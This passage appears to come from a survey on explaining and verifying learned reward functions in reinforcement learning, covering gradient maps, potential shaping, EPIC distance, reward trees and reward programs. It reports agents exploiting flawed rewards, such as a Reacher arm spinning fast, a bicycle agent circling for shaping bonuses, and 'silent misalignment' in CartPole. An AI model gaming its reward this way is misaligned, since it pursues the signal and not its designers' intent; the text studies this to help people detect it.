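The results on TwoGoals and Seaquest support the earlier point that a change in a reward's output need not change behaviour. Michaud and colleagues also point out that a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can substantially alter the policy. They call their methods conservative because they treat every change in output as equally important, and so flag many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. Jenner and Gleave took these limitations as a reason to simplify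 a reward before visualising it.

Michaud and colleagues add that the methods may miss problems altogether and could give engineers a false sense of security, so "conservative" does not mean that they err on the safe side. Later work on robots shows how a reward can look accurate and still have a serious problem.

Nobody appears to have repeated the CoinFlipGoal and Atari experiments themselves. The closest follow-up is by Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, who applied the same gradient method to rewards learned from comparisons. Their simulated robots had to move the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), bring a spoon to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratch an itch. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the results were:

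| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor agents scored higher than the good ones under the learned rewards, so the problem was the rewards rather than the agents' training.

The gradients helped explain what had gone wrong in Feeding. The correct reward falls as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, but the learned reward depended on the signed difference in position, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. Behind the head they disagree, and the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. The derivative for this feature was almost constant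 along the robot's path, whereas the correct derivative would have changed sign as the arm went behind the head.

Tien and colleagues could see this error because their inputs were named quantities instead of pixels, and because they tracked the sign of each derivative over time. The CoinFlipGoal maps show only magnitudes. Tien and colleagues also drew their maps along the paths of agents already trained on the learned reward. The derivative was correct in front of the head, so a map drawn only there would have missed the error. Anyone who wants to check a reward before training an agent, as Michaud and colleagues did, needs another way to find the positions that reveal errors.

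Reacher shows why the size of a derivative can mislead. The agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward rose only slightly with rotation speed, but the agent could increase that speed far beyond anything in the training data. To a first approximation, the reward gained from a feature is

$$\Delta R \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\,\Delta x$$

A feature's effect on the reward depends on how much the feature varies as well as on its derivative, so Tien and colleagues plotted both. In a made-up example, a feature with a derivative of 0.1 that can change by 50 can shift the reward by 5 points, while one with a derivative of 2 that can change by only 0.5 can shift it by 1.

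Learned rewards still pick up accidental features of this kind. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report that such rewards often collapse when a correlation in the training data disappears or reverses, and they use annotators' stated reasons to counter this. Another remedy is to use hand-made inputs for training rather than testing. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a feature for its distance from a laptop that stood near a cup. Every model tied the feature to the original location of the laptop and cup when people corrected only the arm's movements, but one model learned a feature close to the correct one when people moved the laptop away instead.

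## Replacing a reward by a simpler equivalent before explaining it

Two rewards with very different values can rank all policies in the same order, and so set the same objective. An inspector can therefore look for a simpler reward with the same ranking and explain that one instead. The best-understood way to convert one such reward into another is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a way to guide a learning agent without changing what it should learn.

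### Potential shaping in a corridor

Potential shaping starts from a function $\Phi$, the potential, which gives a number to every state. The shaped reward is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A corridor has three cells, A, B and G. The agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. It earns 1 for reaching G, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials of A, B and G are −2, −1 and 0.

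| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

The original reward amounts to "reach G". The shaped reward has five different values and still favors going to G over waiting at A, though someone reading the table might think it encourages waiting. An agent that goes straight from A to G collects 1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.9, while one that stays at A forever collects 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. Under the original reward, these returns are 0.9 and 0. Shaping raises both by exactly 2, and it raises the return from walking back and forth between A and B by the same amount.

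This happens because the shaping terms along any path cancel, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If it does end, the final state must have a potential of zero for that term to vanish. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent starts. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

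The condition on final states matters. If G had a potential of −3, the step from B to G would earn −0.7 and the direct route only 0.47, so the agent would do better by staying at A.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other transformation, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, can change the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress on a bicycle and the agent rode in circles to collect the bonus. The same would happen in the corridor with a bonus of 1.1 for moving from A to B and no penalty for moving back, because walking back and forth would earn about 5.8, compared with 2 for reaching G.

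### Fidelity to the values or to the objective

Learned rewards can easily include unintended shaping. For a standard model of a noisy expert, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations in one fixed environment determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to its values in situations the expert never encounters. A learner shown an expert in the corridor would have no reason to prefer the original reward to the shaped one. Jenner and Gleave point out that human feedback may also be shaped, because people tend to reward progress before the goal has been reached.

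Shaping makes R² a poor guide to whether a surrogate describes the objective. If the shaped corridor reward is the learned reward and its five transitions are weighted equally, a surrogate equal to the original reward has an R² of only 0.36, even though it describes the objective perfectly. A surrogate that reproduces the shaping terms but leaves out the goal has an R² of 0.78. Every policy that starts at A has a return of 2 under this second surrogate, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to go to G. With potentials ten times as large, the two R² values become −0.15 and 0.996.

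*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that the squared distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original without changing the ranking. Conversely, a reward and its negative rank policies in opposite orders, yet they can be arbitrarily close together if both are small.

Local explanations have the same problem. They can describe a reward's values accurately and still mislead people about its objective. At A, the shaped reward for moving to B is 0.9 higher than the reward for staying, and LIME or a counterfactual would correctly show this. But a reader might conclude that the designer wanted the agent to be at B, when B matters only because it leads to G.

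### Searching for the simplest equivalent

Jenner and Gleave's remedy is to simplify the reward before anyone looks at it. They search all rewards $\hat r$ that are equivalent to the learned reward $r$ for the one with the lowest cost $J$, which measures how hard a reward is to read:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

Two rewards count as equivalent here if they differ only by potential shaping. The search for a simpler reward therefore needs to adjust only the potential, which can be a table with one number per state or a small neural network trained by gradient descent. The learned reward can be of any kind, since the method only queries it.

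Jenner and Gleave use two costs. One favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most transitions:

$$J_{\text{sparse}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r(s,a,s'))\big]$$

The other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next:

$$J_{\text{smooth}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_{t+1} - r_t)\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that $r$ gives at step $t$. In both cost functions, $f(x)$ is either $|x|$ or $\log(1+|x|)$. Counting the non-zero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent cannot minimise a count, and a noisy learned reward has few exact zeros. Jenner and Gleave regard each cost function as describing one way a reward can be readable, and suggest showing users the best reward under each.

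The simplest equivalent is not always the reward the designer had in mind. In the corridor, the sparse cost with $f(x) = |x|$ leads to a reward of 0 for moving towards G, −0.09 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B and −0.19 for moving from B to A, rather than the original "1 for reaching G". The absolute values add up to 0.38, compared with 1 for the original reward and 4.2 for the shaped one. This reward ranks policies correctly, but it looks like a penalty for wasting time and includes no positive reward for reaching G. In a larger grid, cancelling a goal's reward would put small penalties on hundreds of other transitions, so keeping the goal's reward can give a lower sparse cost.

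### Known rewards and learned ones

Jenner and Gleave first tested the method in two 10-by-10 gridworlds, on rewards whose simple form they knew. Goal gives a reward of 1 at a square in the top right corner and 0 elsewhere, while Path favours a diagonal route to the goal. They disguised each reward with three potentials: the distance to the goal, its negative, and random numbers. With either cost, the search recovered something close to the original from all three disguises. Path is a useful check because its original reward isn't sparse. That reward still had a lower cost than its shaped versions.

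They also tested mountain car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. The task has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time while an expert drove. The search removed two linear kinds of shaping, except for a constant, and greatly simplified a third, more complex kind.

Simplification gave much less clear results on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained some with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from expert demonstrations, and others from synthetic preferences that they generated from the true reward. In the gridworlds, the rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal tended to stand out a little more. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, simplification helped considerably, especially when the preferences came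 from a shaped version of the true reward, but noise remained.

Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned rewards, since the same search had removed shaping from the known ones. The inference is reasonable and makes the method useful even when the simplified reward is still noisy. However, the gridworld plots cover every possible transition, including many that an expert would never make. Demonstrations provide little information about the reward there, so some of the noise may reflect missing data more than a mistaken objective. Jenner and Gleave also judged readability by looking at the plots, without testing whether other people understood the simplified rewards better.

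### EPIC: comparing rewards without their shaping

Where the true reward is known, one can measure such errors directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance for this purpose. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

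Here $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the first term and raises $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant shift. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which makes the scale irrelevant too:

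$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues applied it to rewards learned in a maze where the agent has to get around a wall. The distances below use transitions from a policy that acts at random, and the returns come from new agents trained on each reward.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | True return |
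|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.04 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 |

The large AIRL distances support Jenner and Gleave's view that the rewards AIRL learned differ from the true reward by more than shaping. Yet the policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made but not on those a new agent tries.

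EPIC can miss errors outside the transitions it samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a rarely visited false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.02 on the random policy's transitions, but 0.40 when they mixed in an expert's transitions. An agent trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4.

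EPIC also needs a reward that is known to be correct. Without one, it can show that two learned rewards agree, but both may be wrong. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and explaining one member of a large group, since larger groups are more likely to be correct. Agreement within a group would be weak evidence if all the methods had learned from the same biased data. Jenner and Gleave's search needs no true reward, but a person has to judge whether the simplified reward is the intended one.

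Later work has improved the measurement without removing this need. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC queries learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that one of their distances had a correlation of 0.86 with the reward lost by optimising the wrong function, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But in a simulated robot-arm task, their sampled estimate of the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimates for all the other rewards were still larger.

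*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives an eight-state example in which EPIC's standard form should always be the same number. It was when every transition was available, but when 77% of them were missing, its standard deviation was 7.36, even though the unshaped reward was only 1. The distance proposed in the paper adds terms that use the observed transitions to cancel shaping, and it was more stable.

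### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

Potential shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but a training run may not find the best one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for certain learning algorithms that keep a running estimate of the return from each action, shaping has the same effect on updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates and training on the original reward. A good potential therefore gives the agent better initial estimates, while a bad one misleads it until experience corrects the error.

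The practical difference can be large. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best return achievable from each state as the potential, which should be ideal guidance. The agents learned quickly with initial estimates of 0, but with 1 or −1 they had not converged after 100,000 steps. In mountain car, Müller and Kudenko added various constants to the potential of every non-final state, and agents solved the task reliably with only two of the settings tried. Bahrpeyma notes that much less theory exists about when shaping makes a task easier than about when it preserves the best policy.

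An inspector can therefore learn the correct objective from a simplified reward and still predict poorly how the trained agent will behave. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge this limitation and expect it to matter most where finding a good policy is hard. To understand why an agent got stuck, the inspector would have to look at the original reward values, including the shaping that the search removed.

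### Recent uses of the equivalence

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used potential shaping to train agents or to select a unique solution. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses such a model to help produce its potentials, and relies on even a wrong potential leaving the ranking unchanged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds a condition that selects one reward from each family of shaped equivalents, though that reward is not necessarily easy to read.

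Jenner and Gleave's search can do little to simplify a language reward model that scores whole responses. Each episode is a single step from the prompt to a terminal state, where the potential must be zero, so shaping can only subtract a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss.

There is more room for shaping if each token, a word or piece of a word, counts as a step. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does the reverse of Jenner and Gleave by turning an explanation into shaping. It computes how much each token contributed to a reward model's score and gives the policy these attributions as extra rewards. The paper argues that this preserves the best policy because the attributions act as potential shaping. But the potential at the end of a response is proportional to the sum of its attributions, which is usually not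 zero. The ranking of responses stays the same if the attributions add up to the score exactly, apart from a constant, because the extra reward then only rescales the score. If the sum is only approximate, the errors can change which response the policy should prefer.

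## Reward functions learned as decision trees

The methods so far all begin with a finished reward function and try to describe or simplify it. A designer can instead restrict the reward from the start to a form that people can read. The learned reward is then its own global explanation, with perfect fidelity, whereas a tree fitted to a network afterwards can differ from the network it is meant to explain. The restricted reward will probably be less accurate, because a readable form may be too simple to express what people want.

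Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, chose decision trees for this purpose. They learned the trees from comparisons between trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions over an episode. One of their test tasks, FoodLava, is small enough to show a whole tree. An agent moves around a square maze with coordinates $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 10. The true reward is 1 in a corner with food, −1 in a strip of lava and 0 elsewhere, and a tree with four leaves can express it exactly:

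```
Is x at most 3?
  yes: reward -1 (lava)
  no:  Is x at least 8?
         no:  reward 0
         yes: Is y at least 8?
                no:  reward 0
                yes: reward +1 (food)
```

Two leaves have a reward of 0 because every leaf covers a rectangle and the neutral area is L-shaped.

### From comparisons to a tree

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the learning method. The refined method first estimates a return $g_i$ for each trajectory $i$ by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all the comparisons. It then divides each return evenly among the trajectory's $T_i$ time steps, so each step receives a credit of $g_i/T_i$.

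Next, the algorithm splits the feature space into boxes by testing one feature at a time against a threshold. The reward of a box is the average credit of the time steps inside it:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\, g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

where $n_{i\ell}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in box $\ell$. The algorithm tries every available split and keeps the one that leaves the fewest comparisons in the wrong order. (Bewley and Lecue had minimised the variance of the credits within each box.) Finally, it prunes the tree, removing splits that don't correct enough comparisons to justify an extra leaf.

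Spreading the credit evenly is crude because it rewards every step in a good trajectory, whether or not that step contributed to the return. Suppose one ten-step trajectory spends five steps in a corridor and five at the food, for a return of 5, and another spends ten steps at the start, for a return of 0. Every step of the first gets a credit of 0.5, so the corridor and the food have the same reward, and an agent has no reason to leave the corridor. Adding a third trajectory that spends ten steps in the corridor, for a return of 0, would lower the corridor's reward to 0.17 and leave the food's at 0.5.

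Bewley and Lecue learned reward trees from the judgments of 62 people, who each compared ten pairs of recorded trajectories per task. The trees worked well for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. In FoodLava, however, one leaf gave a large positive reward to the whole upper third of the maze. Most recorded trajectories that got that far had gone on to the food, so the data barely distinguished reaching the upper third from reaching the food, and the agents stopped short. The method did much better when it collected comparisons while the agent was learning and took the answers from the true reward. In a randomly chosen run of that kind, the region with the highest reward began at $x = 7.95$ and $y = 8.06$, almost exactly where the food did.

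A second failure shows how a readable reward can help with diagnosis. In RoboCar, a car has to reach a goal among obstacles. The tree learned from people's choices correctly gave its highest reward near the goal. Farther away, it penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position, and within the corridor it rewarded facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue could explain both rules. In most successful recordings, the goal was straight ahead. Successful cars had also often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while unsuccessful ones had driven straight towards the goal and got stuck. Such a precise diagnosis would be hard to extract from a neural network. But the agents' odd behaviour had already revealed a problem, so this is better evidence that trees help people explain failures than that they help people predict them.

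### Trees against neural networks in a flight simulator

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks in a simplified simulator, where an agent flies one jet relative to another. In Follow, it has to turn and fly in formation. In Chase, it pursues an erratic jet without dropping below an altitude of 50, and in Land, it approaches a runway. The learner receives 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll. In each run the agent flew 200 trajectories, and a known true reward decided 1,000 comparisons between them. The measure is the regret ratio:

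$$\frac{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $J$ is a return under the true reward, for an agent that uses the true reward, uses the learned one, or acts at random. A ratio of 0 means that learning the reward cost nothing, and 1 means that the agent did no better than chance. These are the medians over ten runs:

| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree split by comparisons | Tree split by variance |
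|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Linear in 3 features | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | 4 terms, one of them a sudden drop | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 15 terms, 4 of them sudden drops | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the better splitting rule, readable trees of about 20 leaves had between 4 and 12 percentage points more regret than a network. The negative value means that agents did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave more helpful guidance during the task. On Follow and Land, the trees ordered more of the collected comparisons correctly than the networks did, but the agents that used the trees flew worse.

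The loss in performance was largest on the simplest reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes more complex and nonlinear, but say this needs further experiments, since three tasks that differ in many ways are not enough to confirm it. All three true rewards are also sums of single-feature effects, so the tasks don't test interactions between features, which matter a lot for explanation. A model with one graph per feature could represent each of these rewards exactly, but the comparison does not include one.

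Bewley and colleagues then degraded the data in four ways, with five runs for each setting: they used fewer comparisons, used fewer trajectories, made some answers wrong, and had the judge give too much weight to the latest part of each flight. Neither kind of model got much worse with a quarter of the comparisons or trajectories, and both got significantly worse only when more than about 20% of the answers were wrong. Networks still did better than trees in most cases, but their lead generally shrank as the data got worse. These results are encouraging for learning from people, whose judgements are scarcer and noisier than a formula's.

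*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the method as a way to capture the skill of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good handling but often cannot say what makes it good. The paper reports the same experiments with identical figures, so it adds an application but no independent evidence. Aerospace engineers helped choose the 30 features, but no pilots supplied preferences. The researchers hope to eventually learn one tree per expert and compare the trees to find biases and disagreements.

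### Reading one path and reading the whole tree

The most successful Chase tree has 17 leaves, and the true reward behind it is

$$R = -\big(|d - 20| + 10e + 5\rho + 100\,[h < 50]\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $e$ measures how far that jet is from the line of sight, $\rho$ is the roll angle, and the last term subtracts 100 when the altitude $h$ is below 50. A reader can check the whole tree against this formula. The tree uses all four relevant features in broadly the right way, and it includes the altitude limit. But its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so none of its distance rules separates 20 from 40, although the true reward differs by 20 points. It also tests several features that the true reward ignores. These faults did not visibly hurt performance in the simulator, where the agent that used this tree did slightly better than one that used the true reward.

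A reader can also trace each leaf back to its data. The low-altitude leaf is based on 30 time steps from four trajectories. These trajectories lost all 49 comparisons with trajectories that visited the neighbouring leaf but not this one. Another leaf is based on a single time step, with the jets far apart. Its reward is high only because that step belongs to one of the best flights, so an inspector would probably want to remove the leaf.

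A local explanation needs only one path through the tree. Bewley and colleagues explain a flight of 20 steps that passes through four leaves. The reward rises over the first 16 steps as the gap to the other jet closes, then collapses when the altitude falls below 50. A trainee pilot could follow this explanation without seeing the other 13 leaves. Unlike LIME's word lists, these local explanations are parts of the global one, so they cannot contradict it.

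A path can still leave out the most important information. In RoboCar, Bewley and Lecue compared two late episodes that both ranked in the top tenth under the learned reward. In one the car approached the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it. The path for any step of the second episode correctly states why that step earned its reward, but the reader has to look at other branches to learn that driving towards the goal would have earned more, or that the tree gives high reward to both behaviours. A patient reader can work through the 16 tests in the whole Chase tree, but the method allows up to 100 leaves, which requires 99 tests, and few people could keep that many in mind.

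### Where trees strain

Trees are bad at smooth slopes because the reward is constant within each leaf. Suppose the true reward is the sum of $k$ independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best possible fit for a tree with $L$ leaves then satisfies

$$R^2 \le 1 - L^{-2/k}$$

A tree needs ten leaves to reach an R² of 0.99 with one feature, 100 with two, and 1,000 with three. With 20 leaves and three features, it can reach at most 0.86, while a linear model represents the same reward exactly with three weights. This may partly explain why trees did worst on Follow. The steps in a tree's output also affect training, since an agent gets no additional reward for moving in the right direction until it crosses a threshold.

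Trees easily represent interactions that consist of a few conditions joined by "and", like the food corner in FoodLava, because each condition adds one test to the path. Other interactions need a leaf for nearly every combination of features, as in Binaryworld, where the tree had 420 leaves. An algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time can also miss an interaction entirely, as in the earlier example of a reward for having exactly one of two features on.

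Images are even harder because an object that moves by a few pixels can change the results of all tests that each use a single pixel. Bewley and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying named features.

### Differentiable trees with soft splits

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, train trees directly on images. Each test in a differentiable decision tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and its result is a probability. At node $i$, an input $x$ goes left with probability

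$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned and a larger $\beta$ makes the split sharper. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $P_\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$. The soft reward is the average of the leaf rewards $\rho_\ell$, weighted by these probabilities:

$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(x)\,\rho_\ell$$

This function changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can fit all the splits and leaves together using the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the summed rewards of two trajectories. That removes the need to find a good first split in isolation.

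The smoothness of a soft tree makes its reward harder to read. Suppose a tree has one split, with a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and an input goes left with probability 0.55. The soft reward is 0.55, but someone who reads only the most likely path would expect 1. If an agent trains on the soft reward, the path is again a surrogate with its own error. Using the hard reward instead, which is the output of the most likely leaf alone, makes the path exact.

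In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. Kalra and Brown's true reward is 1 for each step, up to 200, that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre. They trained a tree with three splits on 2,000 comparisons of random behaviour, in which the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the 2.4-unit limit. The resulting tree splits mainly on the pole's angle and has no clear boundary for the cart's position. Agents trained on it did very well from the usual starting position. From the edge of the track, they averaged about 8 with either the soft or the hard reward, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural network reward also did poorly there, averaging 21.

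Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because in normal conditions the agent behaves well for the wrong reason. The problem was visible in the tree before any agent had trained on it. But Kalra and Brown had built the bias into the data and knew which boundary to look for. An inspector without that knowledge would have to notice that something is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong rule.

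Their gridworlds show a handwritten digit in each square, and the reward is the digit's value. With digits from 0 to 3, a tree with three splits can be read as a set of pictures. The first split separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the other two separate the members of each pair. With digits from 0 to 9, the tree has 15 splits, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to interpret. It has one fewer split than the Chase tree, but each split is a pattern over 784 pixels instead of a threshold on a named feature.

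Kalra and Brown also trained trees on two Atari games, using the ranked demonstrations from Brown and colleagues' earlier work. Each split contains a small image-processing layer, so a reader interprets it by looking at the frames it sends most strongly left and right. In Breakout, the tree rewards frames with many missing bricks and seems not to detect the ball hitting a brick. This fits the earlier saliency maps, which centred on the bricks. In Beam Rider, the screen flashes yellow both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life, and the tree gives frames with the flash a reward of 0. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on a neural network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown could not have found the network's problem without training an agent.

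The results below compare the soft and hard versions of the trees under the true rewards. The "balanced" trees were trained with an extra penalty that pushed each split to send about half of the inputs each way, because some leaves went unused without it.

| Test | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (out of 200) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0–3 (% of best return) | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
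| Digits 0–9 (% of best return) | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout score | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Breakout score, balanced | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |
| Beam Rider score, balanced | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

The Atari scores are averages of the middle half of the results. Hard splits did not reduce performance in CartPole and reduced it by 3 to 4 percentage points in the gridworlds. In Atari, they did worse in three of the four comparisons, but the scores varied so much between runs that the size of the reduction is very uncertain. Both versions fell well short of the network. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards are too sparse to guide an agent through a complex game. As with potential shaping, the version of a reward that is easiest to read may be harder to learn from.

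### Readable rewards as programs

The strongest recent result, *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to infer reward functions, written as Python programs, from expert demonstrations. The model writes candidate programs, and *GRACE* scores each one by how well it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to others. The model then revises the programs using examples they got wrong. Programs can use conditions, loops and arithmetic, so they represent both slopes and interactions more compactly than trees.

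The table compares agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's programs, and with GAIL, an older method in which a neural network learns to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. The first two rows are success rates in BabyAI, a set of grid-based tasks with objects and doors. The other rows are average returns for simulated walking and hopping bodies.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
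| BabyAI, many tasks at once | 95% | 92% | 31% |
| BabyAI, open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 |

In BabyAI, GRACE needed only eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL had 2,000. Across these experiments, the readable reward usually performed at least as well as the neural one and often came close to the true reward. The BabyAI comparison somewhat favors GRACE, because its programs read a grid of object codes while GAIL's network had to interpret images. Sapora and colleagues also invented the matching-door task so that the language model could not have been trained on public code for it, and on that task GRACE fell far behind the true reward. Some of its success on the standard tasks may therefore come from the language model's having been trained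 on code for them. GAIL did better on Humanoid, which has the largest state, and Sapora and colleagues think the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers. They consider neural networks better suited to pixels.

A readable program can still reward the wrong thing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward program can be precise and still misaligned if the variables available to it leave out something important about the task. In a task with two doors, GRACE's first correct program left agents stuck, and the search had to add shaping terms to guide them. Anyone inspecting the resulting program has to separate those terms from the goal.

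Other recent work uses simpler forms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses a linear reward and puts any curves or interactions into the features. Each answer to a preference question rules out some combinations of weights. The result is the full set of weights that fit the answers, which also shows how much remains undecided. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews readable preference models for choosing between designs with competing goals. One method it covers replaced a single decision tree with a random forest, which combines many trees, to choose better questions for the user. Each tree is still readable, but the preference now depends on all of them together.

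## What a learner can predict after seeing explanations

The size of a tree or rule set is only a rough guide to how well people will understand it. A more direct test is to show a learner some explanations, ask for predictions of the reward in new cases, and compare the predictions with the reward function's outputs. The learner can be a person or a neural network used in place of a person.

### Pairs of trajectories

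Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert introduced counterfactual trajectory explanations in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Each explanation shows two short stretches of behaviour that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward per step that the learned reward function gives each one. In their illustration, a car receives +4 for driving straight ahead and +2 for swerving towards the other lane. The +4 is hard to interpret alone, but comparing it with the +2 suggests that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane. An observer would need more pairs to tell which.

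Michaud and colleagues made their counterfactual inputs by hand, and some of them could never occur. Here a program finds the counterfactuals, and each is a sequence of actions the agent could have taken. Averaging over steps makes stretches of different lengths comparable, but it also makes the same event look smaller in a longer stretch. A rescue worth 10 points gives an average of 5 over two steps and an average of 2 over five steps.

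The test environment is a 6-by-6 gridworld that represents a burning building, with seven people to rescue, some obstacles and a fire extinguisher. Each run lasts 75 steps. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis version of the work, gives the true reward as 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step at the extinguisher. An agent trained on this reward produced 1,000 demonstrations. AIRL used them to learn the neural network reward that the pairs explain.

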